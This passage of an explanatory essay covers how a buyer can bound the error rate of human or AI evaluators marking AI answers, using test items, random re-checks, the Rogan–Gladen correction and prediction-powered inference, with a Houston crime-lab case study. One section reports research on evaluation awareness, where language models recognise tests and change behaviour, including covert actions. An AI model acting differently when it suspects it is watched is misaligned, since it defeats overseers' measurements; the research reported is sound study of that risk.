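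Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with more than 900 worker-task pairs, in experiments they call preliminary. It significantly reduced error rates at the same or lower cost. Part of this improvement may come from workers skipping items they would have got wrong. Skipping is useful if the buyer can leave some items out, but a buyer who needs a verdict on all 1,000 AI answers has to find somebody else to judge the skipped ones.

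The rule is harsh when there are many test items. Missing 2 of 50 would cost the evaluator her entire bonus, and someone with a true error rate of 4% who never skips would keep it only 13% of the time. She also has to trust the answer key. If each recorded answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, there is a 14% chance that at least one of five is wrong, and the risk is far higher with 50. Even a perfect evaluator could lose her bonus because of a mistake in the key, so the buyer should let her appeal.

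Using few test items avoids this harshness but weakens the incentive to read. With five test items hidden among 1,000 live ones, any given item has about a 0.5% chance of being a test. If she tosses a coin on one item instead of reading it, she loses at most about 2 cents of a $10 bonus on average and saves 25 cents' worth of time. Double or nothing therefore suits short jobs better, where a few test items make up a sizeable share of the work.

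## What happens when evaluators can recognise the test items

An evaluator who recognises a test item can answer it from memory or take extra care over it. Either way, her answer is poor evidence of how she judges the live items. Suppose she recognises a share *r* of the test items and gets all of those right, and her true accuracy on everything else is *a*. Her measured accuracy is then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*.

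Suppose an evaluator is right on 70% of live items, and she recognises 80% of the test items and gets all of those right. If she is also right on 70% of the tests she doesn't recognise, she scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94%. The buyer sees an error rate of 6%, but her error rate on live items is 30%.

The buyer cannot work out *r* and *a* from the score alone. An evaluator who recognises no tests and is right 94% of the time would get the same score as one who recognises half of them and is right on 88% of the rest. The measured error rate is the true rate multiplied by (1 − *r*), so the buyer needs to know *r* to calculate the true rate. A measured rate of 4%, or 2 misses in 50, is consistent with all of the following true error rates.

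| Share of tests recognised | Error rate on live items | Wrong judgements among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 40 |
| 25% | 5.3% | 53 |
| 50% | 8% | 80 |
| 80% | 20% | 200 |
| 90% | 40% | 400 |

A little recognition does little harm, but the true rate climbs steeply once she recognises most of the tests.

Adding more tests of the same kind makes the buyer more confident in the wrong error rate. An evaluator who errs on 30% of live items and recognises 80% of tests will fail about 3 tests in 50, 30 in 500 or 300 in 5,000. The exact 95% intervals for those results are 1.3% to 16.5%, 4.1% to 8.5%, and 5.4% to 6.7%, none of which contains 30%.

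The formula applies to an evaluator who gets every recognised test right. If she instead takes more care over those tests and gets 90% of them right, she scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%, which is far above her 70% accuracy on other items. If she recognises a test but judges it as she would any other item, the score is accurate. An evaluator who mistakes many live items for tests will be careful with those too, which helps the buyer.

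Oleson and colleagues found that one group of workers' accuracy fell from 97% to 85% over four real jobs on CrowdFlower as they learned to recognise the test items. If the group's test score had stayed at 97%, the formula would imply that they recognised 80% of the tests in the last job. This was not an experiment, so other changes between the jobs may also have contributed to the drop. Workers can also identify test items by colluding.

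### Declared and blind tests in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories test their examiners with mock evidence, and accreditation usually requires them to do so every year. These proficiency tests are normally declared, so the examiner knows she is being tested. CSAFE, an American research centre for the statistics of forensic evidence, warns that this knowledge can skew the results. A declared test may also be unlike ordinary casework.

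The Houston Forensic Science Center, the city's crime laboratory, has used blind tests alongside declared ones since 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, prepares mock cases and submits them like real evidence. Staff first studied how real evidence reaches each section so that the mock cases would arrive the same way. A blind case therefore tests the examiner and the rest of the process, from the arrival of the evidence to the final report.

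Forensic Resources' *Houston in the Blind* points out that disguising tests is difficult, but the disguise mostly worked. Of 901 blind cases the laboratory completed between 2015 and 2018, analysts identified 51 (5.7%) as tests. If that were the true recognition rate, a measured error rate of 4% would mean a real one of about 4.2%. The true recognition rate may be higher, since an analyst can suspect a case without reporting it.

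Some of the results are reassuring. Between September 2015 and July 2018, the quality division submitted 317 blind blood samples for alcohol analysis. The laboratory reported no alcohol in any of the 89 samples that contained none. In the other samples, its average results were slightly below all five intended concentrations. Samples meant to contain 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, for example, averaged 0.075. The intended values were theoretical, so part of this gap may come from how staff prepared the blood, which would make it an error in the answer key rather than in the analysis.

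The firearms results are harder to interpret. Firearms examiners compare fired bullets and cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether they came from the same gun. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases from December 2015 to June 2021, in which examiners made 570 determinations. None was unsatisfactory, but examiners called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive when staff knew whether the evidence came from the same gun or different guns.

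An examiner who answers "inconclusive" avoids a wrong identification, much as an evaluator avoids a miss by skipping a test item. A record without errors therefore shows more about examiners' caution than about their ability to tell guns apart. The 570 determinations are also not independent, because each case produced several. If they were independent, a clean record would put the error rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. Counting each case as one test raises that bound to 5.7%, and the right bound is probably somewhere in between.

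Blind cases can also be easier or harder than real ones, even when nobody recognises them. A study that CSAFE summarises examined 376 fingerprints from 144 blind cases in Houston and found that software that scores print quality might be useful. By scoring prints in both blind and routine cases, the laboratory could check whether the test prints were clearer than the real ones.

According to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *September 12, 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), staff submitted 4,078 blind cases in the programme's first ten years and spent roughly 5,000 hours creating the evidence. That is about an hour and a quarter per case, not counting analysis. At that rate, 50 test items would take about 61 hours to prepare, although an AI system's answer is much easier to imitate than a bag of drugs or a fired bullet. The blind cases also helped to confirm a manufacturing defect in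 supplies from Qiagen, a biotechnology company. A test of examiners' skill alone could have missed that defect.

In 2018, the laboratory planned to reach 800 blind tests a year, or 5% of its workload. It submitted 350 in 2024, according to minutes in its March packet, *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). It completed 74 in March and April 2026, 54 of them in toxicology and seized drugs, according to the latest counts, in the May packet of the same name, *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). The May packet does not report how many of the 74 the laboratory got right.

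The monthly goal was 12 submissions in toxicology but only one in firearms. In September 2025, the firearms section had five experienced examiners, so one case a month gives each examiner two or three blind tests a year. So few tests can reveal a problem in the laboratory's procedures, but they cannot measure an individual's error rate. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, argues that the programme puts the laboratory on track to supply the statistics American courts want when deciding whether to admit forensic evidence. That may be realistic for blood alcohol, where blind cases are common, but it will take much longer for firearms.

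### AI respondents and AI-assisted workers

A person used to need attention or memory to recognise a test, but an AI system can now pass many checks on their behalf. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI program that fills in online surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

A buyer therefore cannot assume that whoever passes an attention check has read anything, or is even a person. Attention checks are also nearly useless for choosing an AI judge, because most capable models will follow an instruction to select a given option whether or not they can tell a correct medical answer from a dangerous one.

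The experiment does not show how many respondents in real surveys are AI programs, or that AI programs can pass every kind of test item. A test item about the dose of a medicine, unlike an attention check, requires knowledge that a chatbot may lack. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that survey contamination is real and substantial but argue that Westwood overstates the case and treats distinct risks as one. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected their reply. One of these critics works for Prolific, the recruitment company, and another used to advise it.

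Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found they were not yet doing so. Prolific also has an interest in this study, because two of its employees co-wrote it. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved, called the work rigorous but thought that coordinated human fraud was a broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher, Litman, who reached a similar view. He found that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want to earn money from the survey.

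Whether an AI system helped the evaluator often matters less than whether it helped equally on test and live items. Suppose the evaluator pastes all 1,050 items into the same chatbot and copies its verdicts. If the test items are a fair sample, her score of 48 out of 50 on them is a valid estimate of how accurate those verdicts are. A buyer who wanted a person's independent opinion has still not received one. The chatbot may also have the same blind spots as the AI system whose answers it is judging.

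The estimate is unreliable when the evaluator uses the chatbot differently on test items and live items. If she recognises the tests, judges them herself and leaves the live items to the chatbot, the score measures her own accuracy, but the buyer receives the chatbot's judgements. If the chatbot is more accurate than she is, she could also consult it only when she suspects a test, which would raise her score above her accuracy on the live items.

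### AI judges that recognise an evaluation

An AI judge gives the buyer a different problem, because a language model may have learned from its training data what tests look like. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Needham and colleagues investigated this ability systematically in 2025. It also mentions that an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information-retrieval task.

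Newer measurements come from asking the model whether it was being evaluated and from counting how often it raises the possibility unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified an evaluation 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A buyer who only searched an AI judge's output for remarks about being tested would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

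The buyer cannot use the 45.5% as *r* in the formula. To interpret it, she would also need to know how often the model mistakes ordinary use for an evaluation. If the model gave the same answer for 45.5% of ordinary conversations, it could not tell evaluations from ordinary use at all. The question may also prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while working.

The other method uses a probe, a simple statistical classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in six models. In each model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen evaluation prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

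A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. The probe may also be detecting differences in format or style that happen to accompany evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments that give better evidence of an effect on behaviour. Researchers added thoughts about evaluation to a model's written reasoning or removed them, which changed how often the model took covert actions.

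These studies mostly concern how a model behaves when researchers test its safety. A model marking a thousand answers has less obvious reason to behave well for an examiner, and the honeypots are mixed with live items that look much the same. The studies therefore do not show that AI judges recognise honeypots, but they make it unsafe to assume that AI judges cannot.

The buyer should consider separately whether an AI judge recognises individual test items and whether it recognises the whole batch as a test. If the judge can spot the 50 artificial-looking items among 1,050, its score on them is misleading about the other 1,000. If it treats the whole batch as a test, it handles test and live items alike, and the score may be accurate for that batch. But the buyer may learn little about next month's work, when the judge receives real answers through a different system and takes them for ordinary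 use.

An AI judge can also recognise test items because they were in its training data. If a buyer takes 50 questions from a public benchmark, the training data may have included them along with the right answers. The judge's score will then be too high, even if nothing about the items looks like a test. One advantage of having experts judge private, recent answers is that this is less likely to happen.

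### Signs of recognition

The clearest sign that an evaluator recognises test items is a test score much better than the result of a random re-check. Suppose an evaluator gets 4% of the tests wrong, but an expert who re-judges 100 of her live items, picked at random, finds 12 mistakes. If the expert is right and recognition accounts for the whole difference, the evaluator recognised about two-thirds of the tests and got 12% of the rest wrong, which is 4% of all the tests.

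With only 50 test items, luck could still explain the gap. If she were equally accurate on both sets and made 14 mistakes in total, the chance of 2 or fewer falling among the test items would be about 9%. If she had made 8 mistakes on 200 test items and the same 12 on the other 100 items, the chance of so few falling among the test items would be about 1%.

A real gap between an evaluator's accuracy on test items and on re-checked live work can have causes other than recognition. The test items may be easier than the live ones, or the expert who did the re-check may be stricter than the person who wrote the key. To rule these out, the buyer can compare the evaluator with newcomers who have never seen the test items. If newcomers also do better on the tests than on re-checked live work, the test items are probably easier. If only evaluators with months on the job show the gap, recognition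 is more likely, although they may also do better on the tests because they have learned the scoring guide.

Working time can also suggest that an evaluator has recognised a test item. An evaluator who remembers the answer may need 10 seconds when similar live items take her a minute, while one who suspects a test may spend two minutes on it. A difference in either direction is therefore suspicious. The buyer should compare items of similar length and difficulty, because easy test items take less time even when nobody recognises them. Times are also noisy, since people take breaks with an item open. For an AI judge, the length of its written reasoning could serve the same purpose, but the judge may recognise a test without writing more or less.

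The buyer can also ask evaluators, after a batch, which items they thought were tests. Someone who picks 50 of the 1,050 items at random will name two or three real tests on average. If an evaluator's 50 picks include 30 real tests, the tests are recognisable. The buyer must also count the live items she wrongly names, because someone who calls every item a test will name all 50 real ones. Asking works well when trying out a new test set on people with no stake in the result, but an evaluator who profits from recognising the tests has no reason to admit it.

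None of these signs proves dishonesty. An honest evaluator can't help remembering an unusual answer she marked last week, and she may not know that the buyer wants her to treat it as new.

### Remedies and their limits

Fresh test items stop evaluators from answering from memory. Each needs a new expert judgement, so the cost rises with every batch, and evaluators can still recognise a new item as a test if it looks artificial. A larger pool and better disguise help with both problems, but new items also make scores harder to compare over time. If an evaluator's error rate rises from 4% to 8% after a change of items, she may have been recognising the old items, or the new ones may be harder. A buyer can mix old and new items in the same batch to compare them under the same conditions, but if 50 tests are split into two sets of 25, only a large difference will be detectable.

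Another remedy is to draw the test items at random from live work and leave their wording and format unchanged. A test item then differs from the other items only in having a recorded right answer. This is also the best defence against an AI judge that notices artificial material, provided the buyer gives the judge the same instructions and settings for every item. The items lose this protection when they are reused, because evaluators can remember a natural item as easily as an invented one. To test for rare errors, the buyer may still have to add altered answers, which some evaluators may recognise.

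Random re-checks have no test items to recognise, so *r* is zero. The evaluator may know that the buyer will re-check 5% of her judgements, but she can't tell which ones, so she has to be careful on all of them. The statistics for generalising from the re-checked sample to the whole batch are the same whether the evaluator is a person or a model.

The expert should give her verdict before seeing the evaluator's, or she may be too inclined to agree with it. Re-checks also come too late to teach the evaluator during the batch or to stop a bad one in her first hour. Unlike test items, re-checks cannot be reused across evaluators. If 20 people each mark a different set of 1,000 answers, the buyer can test them all with the same 50 items, but re-checking 50 judgements from each person takes 1,000 expert judgements.

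A buyer can reduce that expense by using the two methods for different purposes. Inexpensive, reused test items can catch people who click at random, even if regular workers recognise many of the items. A smaller number of re-checks can measure the accuracy of those who pass. The re-checked items can later serve as tests for other evaluators, since they come from live work and an expert has already judged them. The evaluators who first judged them should not see them again as tests.

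## What the test results support about a whole batch

The evaluator judged 48 of 50 test items correctly, but the buyer wants to make a claim about her verdicts on the 1,000 live items, for example that no more than a certain number are wrong. The buyer can base that claim on the test results, which requires several assumptions about how similar the test items and live items are, or on an expert's re-check of a random sample of the live verdicts, which requires far fewer.

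### From the test score to the live work

The argument from the test score has four steps, and the score cannot confirm any of the assumptions behind them.

1. The buyer counts 2 disagreements with the answer key as 2 errors. This assumes that the key is correct. With 50 items, each mistake in the key can move the measured error rate by two percentage points.
2. The buyer applies her error rate on test items to live items of the same kind. This assumes exchangeability. If the live items are subtler, or if she recognises the tests, she may err on 4% of test items and 8% of live ones, which would make 80 live verdicts wrong instead of 40.
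3. The buyer applies her results at the moments when a test came up to the whole batch. This assumes that she is stable. If all 50 tests fall in the first half of the work, and tiredness raises her error rate from 4% to 12% in the second half, she again gets 80 live verdicts wrong.
4. The buyer carries a single overall rate from the test set to the batch. This assumes that both contain the same mix of good and bad answers, or that the buyer knows both mixes and adjusts for the difference.

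Full exchangeability would also require test and live items to have the same mix of good and bad answers. A buyer who deliberately tests with extra bad answers can instead make a weaker assumption, that test and live items are alike within each kind, and correct for the mix afterwards.

If an evaluator misses 2 of 50 test items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on her miss rate is 12.1%. That bound allows only for chance in which items she missed.

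### What a random re-check guarantees

Suppose the evaluator has finished and can no longer change her verdicts. Software picks 50 of the 1,000 at random, and an expert who has not seen them reaches the same verdict on all 50. If *D* of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

C(1,000 − *D*, 50) ÷ C(1,000, 50).

This probability is 5.2% when *D* is 56 and 4.9% when *D* is 57, so the buyer can say with 95% confidence that at most 56 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The binomial formula for 50 clean tests gives a bound of 5.8%, or 58 in 1,000. The new bound is lower because the 50 re-checked verdicts belong to the batch and are no longer in doubt. The gap is larger in small batches.

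| Live verdicts in the batch | Most that may be wrong after 50 clean re-checks | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | about 580 | 5.8% |

The guarantee comes from the random draw. The bound holds even if the evaluator spotted every test item, misread one rule in the scoring guide, or handed the last 300 answers to a chatbot, because none of that affects which verdicts the software picks. It also holds whether her errors are spread out or bunched together. If the 1,000 verdicts came from 20 evaluators, the bound would apply to their pooled work.

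Strict limits on errors still require many re-checks. To show that at most 10 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, the expert has to re-check 238 without finding an error. The number rises to 777 to show that at most one is wrong, and to 950 to show that none are.

Errors in the sample raise the bound quickly. If the expert finds 2 in 50, up to 118 of the 1,000 verdicts may be wrong. If the expert cannot settle 3 answers and the buyer cautiously counts them as errors, the bound rises from 56 to 145. If the buyer drops them instead, the claim covers only answers that an expert can settle, and the statement should include this limit.

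The buyer can also lose the guarantee by sampling carelessly. The 50 must come from a list of all 1,000 verdicts, and nobody may swap a tedious item for an easier one. The buyer must also fix the sample size in advance and accept the first result. If 57 verdicts are wrong, a single sample has a 4.9% chance of containing none of them, but a buyer who draws up to three samples and reports the first clean one has a 14% chance of finding a clean sample. The expert's verdicts must also be right. Otherwise, the bound limits only how often the evaluator disagrees with the expert.

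Test items can come close to this guarantee if the buyer draws them at random from the same pile as the live work and spreads them at random through it, and if the evaluator treats them the same way as the live items.

### Reweighting to the live mix

Suppose the buyer now tests the evaluator more thoroughly, with 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers. She judges 98 of the acceptable ones and 80 of the unacceptable ones correctly, so she scores 89% on this even set. If 95% of the live answers are acceptable, her expected accuracy on them is

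0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%.

A buyer who applied the 89% to the live work would expect 110 wrong verdicts in 1,000, when the right figure is 29.

| Acceptable share of live answers | Her accuracy | Good answers rejected per 1,000 | Bad answers accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 10 | 100 |
| 70% | 92.6% | 14 | 60 |
| 90% | 96.2% | 18 | 20 |
| 95% | 97.1% | 19 | 10 |
| 99% | 97.8% | about 20 | 2 |

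The same method works for other differences between the two sets. If medical questions make up half of the test items but a tenth of the live ones, the buyer can measure the evaluator's accuracy on medical and other questions separately, then weight each result by that category's share of the live items. This corrects only for differences that somebody has thought of and counted.

Reweighting also makes the result on the 100 acceptable items count for 95% of the total, so nearly all of the margin of error comes from those items. Her reweighted error rate is 2.9%, with a 95% margin of about 2.6 points either way. A random draw of 200 items would give a slightly smaller margin of 2.3 points, but would contain only about 10 bad answers.

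### Correcting the number of flags

So far, the buyer has known that 95% of the live answers are acceptable. In practice this is often the very thing the buyer is paying to find out. All the buyer sees is that the evaluator flagged 59 of the 1,000 answers as unacceptable. In the example, this is how the 59 came about:

| True state of the answer | She accepts | She flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
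| Acceptable | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Unacceptable | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

The buyer cannot see the rows of this table, only the totals at the bottom, but the test items have provided an estimate of her sensitivity (80%) and her specificity (98%). Let *b* be the true share of bad answers and *f* the share she flags. She flags most of the bad answers and a few of the good ones, so

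*f* = *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for *b* gives

*b* = (*f* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.059 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.039 ÷ 0.78, which is 0.05. The corrected total is 50 bad answers, which is the true number. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper is about medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is.

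The correction fixes the total but leaves each verdict unchanged. Only 40 of the 59 flags are right, and 10 of the 941 answers she accepted are bad. Correcting the labels would require reversing 29 verdicts, and the buyer can't tell from the formula which ones. The corrected total is useful to a buyer who wants to know how good the AI system is, but not to one who plans to publish the 941 accepted answers.

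The corrected total is also unreliable when bad answers are rare, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the evaluator's false alarms. If she had wrongly flagged 4 of the 100 acceptable test items instead of 2, the same 59 flags in the live work would give an estimate of 25 bad answers instead of 50. With 6 false alarms in the test, the estimate would be slightly below zero. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, states that an estimate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. A negative estimate is a sign that luck or a false assumption has affected the inputs, so a buyer should not just report it as zero.

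If an evaluator flags good and bad answers equally often, her flags carry no information about which answers are bad. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero.

The correction also assumes that test and live items of the same kind are alike. If the evaluator catches 80% of the errors planted in the test items but only 50% of the AI system's own, subtler errors, she will flag about 44 live answers. The formula would then estimate that 31 answers are bad, when 50 are.

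### The same correction for AI judges

Developers often measure an AI system by the share of its answers that an AI judge marks as correct. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most such set-ups either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining its answers to several prompts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction instead in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked, which serves the same purpose as a set of test items.

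Their main example is a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half of an AI system's answers are correct, this judge passes 60% of all the answers. If 95% are correct, it passes 87%. The raw score therefore overstates the accuracy of systems that are correct less than 75% of the time and understates it for those above 75%. The judge's errors may account for part of an apparent improvement, or of an apparent lack of one.

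Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the live answers and the calibration sample. They simulated this judge marking 1,000 answers, with 200 calibration labels, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true scores. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few of the 21 values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so it shows that the formula works but not that the assumptions hold in practice.

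The researchers then tried real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs and used a tenth of the human votes as a calibration sample. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for each of six models. But the average interval was between 18 and 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish between two models of similar quality.

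For the evaluator with 59 flags, the formula gives a range of 0 to about 85 bad answers, even with 200 test items. The researchers offer a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels between acceptable and bad answers. Here it would assign about 170 of the 200 to acceptable answers, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty. That would narrow the range somewhat but leave only about 30 items for measuring how many bad answers she misses.

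A buyer who can get 200 trusted labels might do better to skip the evaluator and have an expert judge 200 of the 1,000 live answers, picked at random, to estimate the share of bad ones directly. If 10 of the 200 were bad, the estimate would be 50 in the batch, with a 95% range of about 23 to 77. Lee and colleagues examined when a corrected AI judge beats this method, assuming that the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right more than about 85% of the time to have any advantage, even when half the answers are correct. A judge that is right 90% of the time has an advantage only if between 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition for an advantage, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini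 did meet it on AlpacaEval, another collection of comparisons.

### Prediction-powered inference

The buyer can also use both the evaluator's 1,000 verdicts and the expert's random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a simple share, it starts with the share that the evaluator flagged and subtracts her average error in the re-checked sample:

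estimate = share flagged − average of (her flag − the expert's flag),

where a flag counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0.

Suppose the expert re-checks 200 of the 1,000 live answers, reverses 4 of the evaluator's flags, and finds 2 bad answers that the evaluator accepted. On balance, the evaluator flagged 2 too many in 200, or 1%. Subtracting this from her 5.9% flag rate gives an estimate of 4.9%, or 49 bad answers in the batch. The 95% range is about 28 to 70, compared with 23 to 77 when the buyer uses the expert's verdicts alone. The evaluator's work narrows the range because her errors are rarer than bad answers and vary less from sample to sample.

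The method needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity and no assumption about why the predictions are wrong. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities, and compared how many trusted labels a researcher needs to establish a finding with and without machine predictions.

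| Finding | Labels with predictions | Labels without |
|---|---|---|
| Modified sites are more common in disordered regions of proteins | 316 | 799 |
| More than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Part of the Amazon rainforest has disappeared | 21 | 35 |
| Median expression of a yeast gene exceeds a set level | 764 | 900 |

The savings range from 60% for the proteins to 15% for the gene. In all these cases, treating the machine's predictions as the truth gave an interval that missed the right value.

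The basic method requires the trusted sample to come from the same population as the rest. A random re-check ensures this, but a stock of test items usually doesn't. If the buyer applied the formula to the even set of 100 good and 100 bad test items, the evaluator's 2 false alarms and 20 misses would make it look as if she flagged far too few answers. The estimate would be 5.9% + 9%, or 149 bad answers instead of 50. Angelopoulos and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they used trusted labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014. The share of plankton had changed between the two years, so they had to use a modified method that allows for such a change.

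This explains why researchers have recently recommended different corrections. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and they also found it less biased in simulations. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration sample and the live work. Chen and colleagues assume that the answers given a trusted label are chosen at random, whereas Lee and colleagues have in mind a calibration set built in advance and reused. A buyer with random re-checks should therefore use prediction-powered inference, and one with only a fixed set of test items should use Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen still requires the judge to treat each kind of answer the same way in the test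 items and the live work, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption.

### How many trusted labels a judge can save

There is a limit to what any such method can gain from an AI judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied the case where each answer is right or wrong, people give trusted verdicts on a random sample, and an AI judge marks as many answers as the buyer likes. They proved that the judge can stretch the trusted labels by a factor of at most

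1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This holds for every method that gives an unbiased estimate without modelling individual prompts.

They then showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The factor is then at most 2, so such a judge can save at most half the trusted labels. If an expert would need to judge 400 answers without the judge, they would still need to judge at least 200 with it.

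The reason is easiest to see when a model gives 50 bad answers in 1,000 and a judge gives 50 wrong verdicts, so that the judge's mistakes are as common as the bad answers it is supposed to detect. If the judge flags all 50 bad answers along with 50 good ones, the factor is 1.9. If it misses 25 bad answers and flags 25 good ones, the factor is only 1.3, even though it flags the right number of answers, 50. The buyer could not know that this total was right without the trusted labels.

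The evaluator with 59 flags falls just outside the limit. She is right on 97.1% of the answers and the AI system on 95%, which gives a maximum factor of about 2.1. However, her high accuracy does not guarantee an accurate total. She gives 29 wrong verdicts in 1,000, and if they were all false alarms, her raw count would be 29 too high. In the example it is only 9 too high because her misses offset some of her false alarms.

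Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor for real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it stayed below 2 except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, it sometimes came close to 2 with GPT-4 as the judge but never exceeded it. Developers have since replaced these models, but the theorem still applies because it depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it judges. It matters most for the newest models, since the developer of the best model has no better one to use as the judge.

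The limit does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where the judge is better than the model. With prediction-powered inference, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can make a set of labels as useful as one up to 4 times larger. The researchers point out that the limit also applies to crowd workers if their majority verdict is less accurate than the model.

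### A model statement

A buyer who reports any of these results should explain what they are based on. For AI judges, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether the result is raw or corrected, which correction the researchers used, how they chose the calibration sample, how large it was, and which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers. It also recommends reporting the judge's accuracy on each kind of answer, with confidence intervals. Researchers who use one calibration sample for several AI models should justify this, because a judge may be more lenient towards one model's answers than another's.

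A buyer's statement about a human evaluator's accuracy should name the batch and the period, because her accuracy in March does not establish her accuracy in June, when the AI system may be making different mistakes. The statement should also define "error" and the confidence level. A buyer who issues 100 such statements at 95% confidence should expect up to about five of them to be false.

A statement based on the original 50 test items might read:

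The evaluator judged 1,000 AI answers between 2 and 13 March 2026, along with 50 test items from the buyer's stock. She made 2 errors on the test items, meaning verdicts that differed from the answer key. With 95% confidence, her error rate on items like these is at most 12.1%. Applying this limit to the 1,000 live verdicts assumes that the key is correct, she treated test and live items alike, her accuracy did not change during the period, and both sets contain the same mix of items.

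With 50 clean re-checks, the buyer can make a stronger claim on fewer assumptions:

> The evaluator gave 1,000 verdicts on AI answers between 2 and 13 March 2026. After she had finished, software picked 50 of those answers at random, and an expert who had not seen her verdicts judged them and reached the same verdict on each. With 95% confidence, at most 56 of her 1,000 verdicts are wrong under version 3 of the scoring guide. This assumes that the draw was random, that nobody replaced a sampled item or changed a verdict afterwards, and that the expert judged all 50 correctly.

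## Why assurance about a batch does not certify a single judgement

The evaluator missed 2 of her 50 test items, so the buyer's best estimate is that about 4% of her 1,000 live judgements are wrong. Very different batches can produce that figure. For example, she might get 1% of 950 routine items wrong and 60% of 50 hard ones.

| Live items | Number | Her error rate | Wrong judgements expected |
|---|---|---|---|
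| Routine | 950 | 1% | 9.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.95% | 39.5 |

The test result was accurate for the whole batch, but her verdict on any hard item is more likely to be wrong than right. A buyer who knew which 50 items were hard would do better to reverse her verdicts on all of them.

Fifty test items drawn at random from the same mix contain only two or three hard ones on average. The evaluator's total score cannot show whether her errors are concentrated on hard items. She has a 3.95% chance of missing each randomly drawn item, so her number of misses has the same distribution as if she erred on 3.95% of every kind of item. If somebody had labelled the test items by difficulty, the buyer might notice that both misses were on hard ones. But 2 misses on 3 hard items are consistent with an error rate on such items anywhere from 9% to 99%.

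A random re-check has the same limit. If 50 re-checks find no errors, the buyer can say that at most 56 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, but all 50 hard ones could still be wrong.

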